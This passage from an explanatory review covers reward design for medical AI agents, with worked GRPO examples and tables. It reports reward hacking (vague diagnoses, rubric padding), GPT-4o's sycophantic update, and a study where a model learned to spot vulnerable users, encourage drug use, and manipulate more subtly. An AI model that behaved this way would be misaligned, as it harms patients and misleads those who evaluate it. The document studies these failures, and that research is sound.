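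Here μ is the patient's hidden condition, a is the action, n is the number of questions, and U is a utility from a table the researchers wrote. If the action has a utility of 0.90 and the agent asked three questions, the reward is 0.90 − 3 × 0.03 = 0.81. A fourth question is worthwhile only if it is expected to raise the utility by more than 0.03.

Murphy and Saenz knew every probability in their simulators, so they could calculate the policy with the highest expected reward. This policy, which they call the oracle, averages 3.9 questions in diagnostics.

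They compared outcome-only training with a version that adds credit for reducing uncertainty:

$$R_{\text{train}} = U(\mu, a) - 0.03\,n + \lambda \sum_t (H_{t-1} - H_t)$$

H_t, the entropy after question t, measures uncertainty about the patient's condition and is zero when the condition is certain. If two conditions are equally likely and an answer makes one of them 90% likely, entropy falls by 0.37. With λ = 0.2, that adds 0.07 to the reward, more than twice the penalty for asking the question. The researchers trained a third, "decoupled" version separately to gather findings and to choose an action from them. They tested every agent on the original reward, without the added credit.

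### Fewer questions and missed emergencies

The table gives results for 60 diagnostic cases the agents had not trained on. "Moderate cases solved" is the share of the 35 moderately ill patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts came within 0.03 of the oracle's reward.

| Agent | Average reward | Reward in emergencies | Moderate cases solved | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
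| Outcome-only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With uncertainty credit | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
| Decoupled, best version | 0.329 | 0.248 | 63% | 4.4 |
| Decoupled, end of training | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Outcome-only training raised the average reward but lowered the reward in emergencies. In one abdominal-pain emergency, the oracle asks four questions and chooses emergency treatment, earning a reward of 0.83. In 6 of 12 attempts, the outcome-only agent asked one question and then admitted the patient to hospital without emergency treatment, earning a reward of 0.17. Murphy and Saenz call this premature commitment.

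The test set contained only two emergencies, so the fall from 0.160 to 0.098 is an illustration rather than a reliable estimate. The results for moderately ill patients are better evidence that the uncertainty credit helped, because they come from 35 patients and three training runs per method. The agent trained with this credit still asked barely half as many questions as the oracle.

The decoupled agent's apparent success in emergencies is even weaker evidence. Murphy and Saenz trained it once and used the test cases to pick its best version. By the end of training, its advantage in emergencies had disappeared. The best version also asked patients with minor problems too many questions, and the share of those cases it solved fell from 48% to 4%.

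Refill triage, where seven of the 60 patients were high-risk, showed the same pattern as diagnostics. The researchers first trained the model to imitate careful example conversations, which gave an average reward of 0.318 overall and 0.195 for high-risk patients. Outcome-only GRPO then raised the overall average to 0.431 and cut the number of questions from 2.8 to 1.3, but the high-risk reward fell to 0.032, below the untrained model's 0.151. The uncertainty credit protected high-risk patients early in training, but their reward had dropped to 0.043 by the end.

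These results all come from one small model and synthetic patients who answer every question clearly and correctly. No clinical experts validated the utilities. The experiments can show how a reward changes an agent's behaviour, but not how often a real system would miss an emergency.

### Why the average rose

The average reward in diagnostics rose by 0.034 after outcome-only training. The agent asked 0.68 fewer questions per patient, which alone added 0.020 to the average. The reward in emergencies fell by 0.062, but only two of the 60 patients were emergencies, so this lowered the average by 0.002.

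A much worse agent could still have earned a higher average reward. In the abdominal case, emergency treatment has a utility of 0.95 and admission 0.20. If the same utilities applied to both emergency patients, an agent that wrongly admitted them would lose 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 points. Asking one fewer question in each of the 60 cases, with its other decisions unchanged, would add 60 × 0.03 = 1.8 points, for a net gain of 0.3.

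But this shortcut is not the best policy under the reward function. The oracle maximises the same reward and asks more questions than any of the outcome-only agents. The training method is therefore also a cause, because it can settle on an easy improvement and never reach the best policy.

GRPO can train a model to ask too few questions. Suppose it compares four conversations about the same emergency, with one, two, three and four questions, and all four end in admission instead of the emergency treatment the patient needs. The rewards are 0.17, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.08, and the advantages are +1.16, +0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. The model learns to ask fewer questions, although this patient needed more. If the longest conversation had ended in emergency treatment, its reward would have been 0.83 and its advantage +1.50. The other three would have had negative advantages, so training would have reinforced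 the longest conversation. An agent that rarely reaches the right treatment will mostly be trained on groups like the first, in which no conversation reaches it.

Murphy and Saenz also tested whether GRPO could repair a model trained on too few emergencies. When they removed all emergencies from its example conversations, the model never chose emergency treatment, so GRPO had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30%, the model could solve each of 14 test emergencies at least once in 12 attempts but usually handled them badly. GRPO with the uncertainty credit then raised its average reward in emergencies from −0.285 to 0.092. The model learned to avoid the worst outcomes, but it didn't learn the right procedure and could solve only two of the 14 emergencies.

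### How much to reward a question

In the titration task, a useful question lowered entropy by about 0.33, so its credit was 0.33λ. Murphy and Saenz reasoned that the credit should roughly cover the 0.03 cost, which gives a λ of about 0.1:

| λ | Credit minus cost, per useful question | Questions asked | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.030 | 1.40 | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | −0.020 | 1.24 | −0.010 |
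| 0.1 | +0.003 | 2.67 | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | +0.036 | 4.10 | −0.091 |

At λ = 0.1, the agent asked about as many questions as the oracle, which averages 2.8. But the agent's average reward was lower than the untrained model's −0.022, so asking the right number of questions did not lead to better decisions. Asking questions can gain little on this task, because even the oracle beats the best fixed action by only 0.075.

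The agent with λ = 0.03 asked the fewest questions and earned the highest reward on patients at high risk of a clot. Murphy and Saenz attribute a similar result, from training only on outcomes, to treating aggressively with little information. The reward on patients at risk of clots does not measure whether such treatment harms patients at risk of bleeding.

Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how useful a question is. Suppose a patient has a 95% chance of a minor illness, and a worrying answer lowers it to 60%. The agent is now less certain, so the formula as printed subtracts 0.09 at λ = 0.2, even though the question may have revealed an emergency. Later questions can offset this penalty, because the total credit depends only on the uncertainty at the start and end. GRPO also adds the credit to the reward for the whole conversation, so the model still does not learn which question helped.

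*PCQC* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to individual questions. At one point in a conversation, the model proposes four questions. A simulated patient with access to the full record answers all of them, and another language model estimates the probability of the correct diagnosis after each answer. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7, the last question gets a credit of +1.44 and the others get negative credits. The model learns from all four questions, though the conversation continues with only one.

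The researchers tested this on four sets of multiple-choice diagnostic cases:

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 49.5% | 1.46 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 58.7% | 2.25 |
| GRPO with credit for each question | 63.1% | 1.51 |

Outcome-only training made this model ask more questions. Its reward had no penalty per question, which suggests that the 0.03 penalty caused much of the drop in questions in Murphy and Saenz's experiments. A drop can also occur without a penalty, since ATPO, another method that Li and colleagues tested, had none and cut the average to 1.16 questions. Li and colleagues' accuracy figures count a missed heart attack the same as a missed rash, so they do not show whether the extra credit made the agent safer.

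Rewarding an agent only for asking good questions would not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues rewarded both a correct diagnosis and coverage of questions that medical annotators considered important. Without the diagnosis reward, the agent scored higher for efficiency on cases from hospital records, but its diagnosis score fell from 44.6 to 36.4. Removing the question reward also lowered the diagnosis score, to 38.8.

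A model can exploit even a reward for correct diagnoses. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that added rare diseases to every answer or gave diagnoses so vague that they matched many illnesses. The researchers added a penalty for diagnoses that contradict the facts of the case or that also match most of the illnesses the patient's doctors had considered and ruled out.

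### Approval from users

Much health advice has no single correct answer that a program can check. Developers can instead reward answers that users like, but a patient may prefer reassurance to a warning.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version flattered users, "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes to memory and training data.

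Before the release, OpenAI's tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse. It describes no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown. OpenAI named mental health and risky behaviour among its concerns, but it did not report how often the update gave harmful health advice.

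To isolate the effect of approval, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use, and some gave better ratings when it encouraged them to give in. The model soon learned to do so. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, it identified them from their background information and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice. An average over all users would hardly change, much as Murphy and Saenz's average did not reveal two emergencies.

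Two repairs worked only partly. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in a booking task it led the trained model to replace an obvious lie with subtler manipulation. The experiments measured the model's behaviour with simulated users. It is a plausible assumption that some real patients would reward dangerous encouragement.

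Studies of real users have found less serious effects. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), researchers trained a chatbot to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate goodbyes. When the researchers gave these reactions a large weight, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) is more relevant to clinical agents. It reports that users often gave a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so models that predicted approval favoured long answers over questions. A clinical agent trained on such ratings might stop asking about symptoms even without a penalty for each question.

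### Checklists that reward more advice

Another option is a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should contain. A second language model grades each criterion, and the reward is usually the weighted share that the answer meets:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and s_i is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for chest pain has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is advising the patient to call an ambulance. An answer that omits only this advice scores 0.9, while one that includes it and meets two other criteria scores 0.3.

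The model can exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical questions with a weak or a strong grader, then had three more capable models check the grades. The share of newly earned credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. Common grading errors included accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for high scores given when the required information or action is missing altogether.

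A better grader solved only part of the problem. Judges preferred the model trained with the strong grader on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. Without the rubric, they found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. The rubrics the team examined gave 90.2% of their weight to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out.

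*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that, after training, a model met more of the detailed criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. But its score fell by half on a separate set of criteria about whether the answer made the right decision for that patient. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

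Before training, the researchers also measured the incentive by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as harmless rewording changed it. A model could therefore omit the most important advice, name one more item and still receive a higher reward.

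They then tried several changes to the training:

| Training | Detailed criteria met | Right decision for the patient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Usual sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Usual sum, with answers 42% shorter | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that count only if all are met | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

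Shorter answers barely helped, so length alone does not explain the damage. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, which is good evidence that adding up separate points caused part of it. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that rubrics contain too few penalties, may account for some of the rest. Imitating example answers from the same dataset, without reinforcement learning, raised the score for the right decision to 66.3. Language models were the judges in both studies, so the size of the harm to real patients is uncertain.

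The failure conditions in the last version resemble a hard limit. If an answer delays urgent care, for example, the whole group of criteria about urgent care earns no points. But the model still earns points from the other groups, so it can make up some of the loss with more advice elsewhere.
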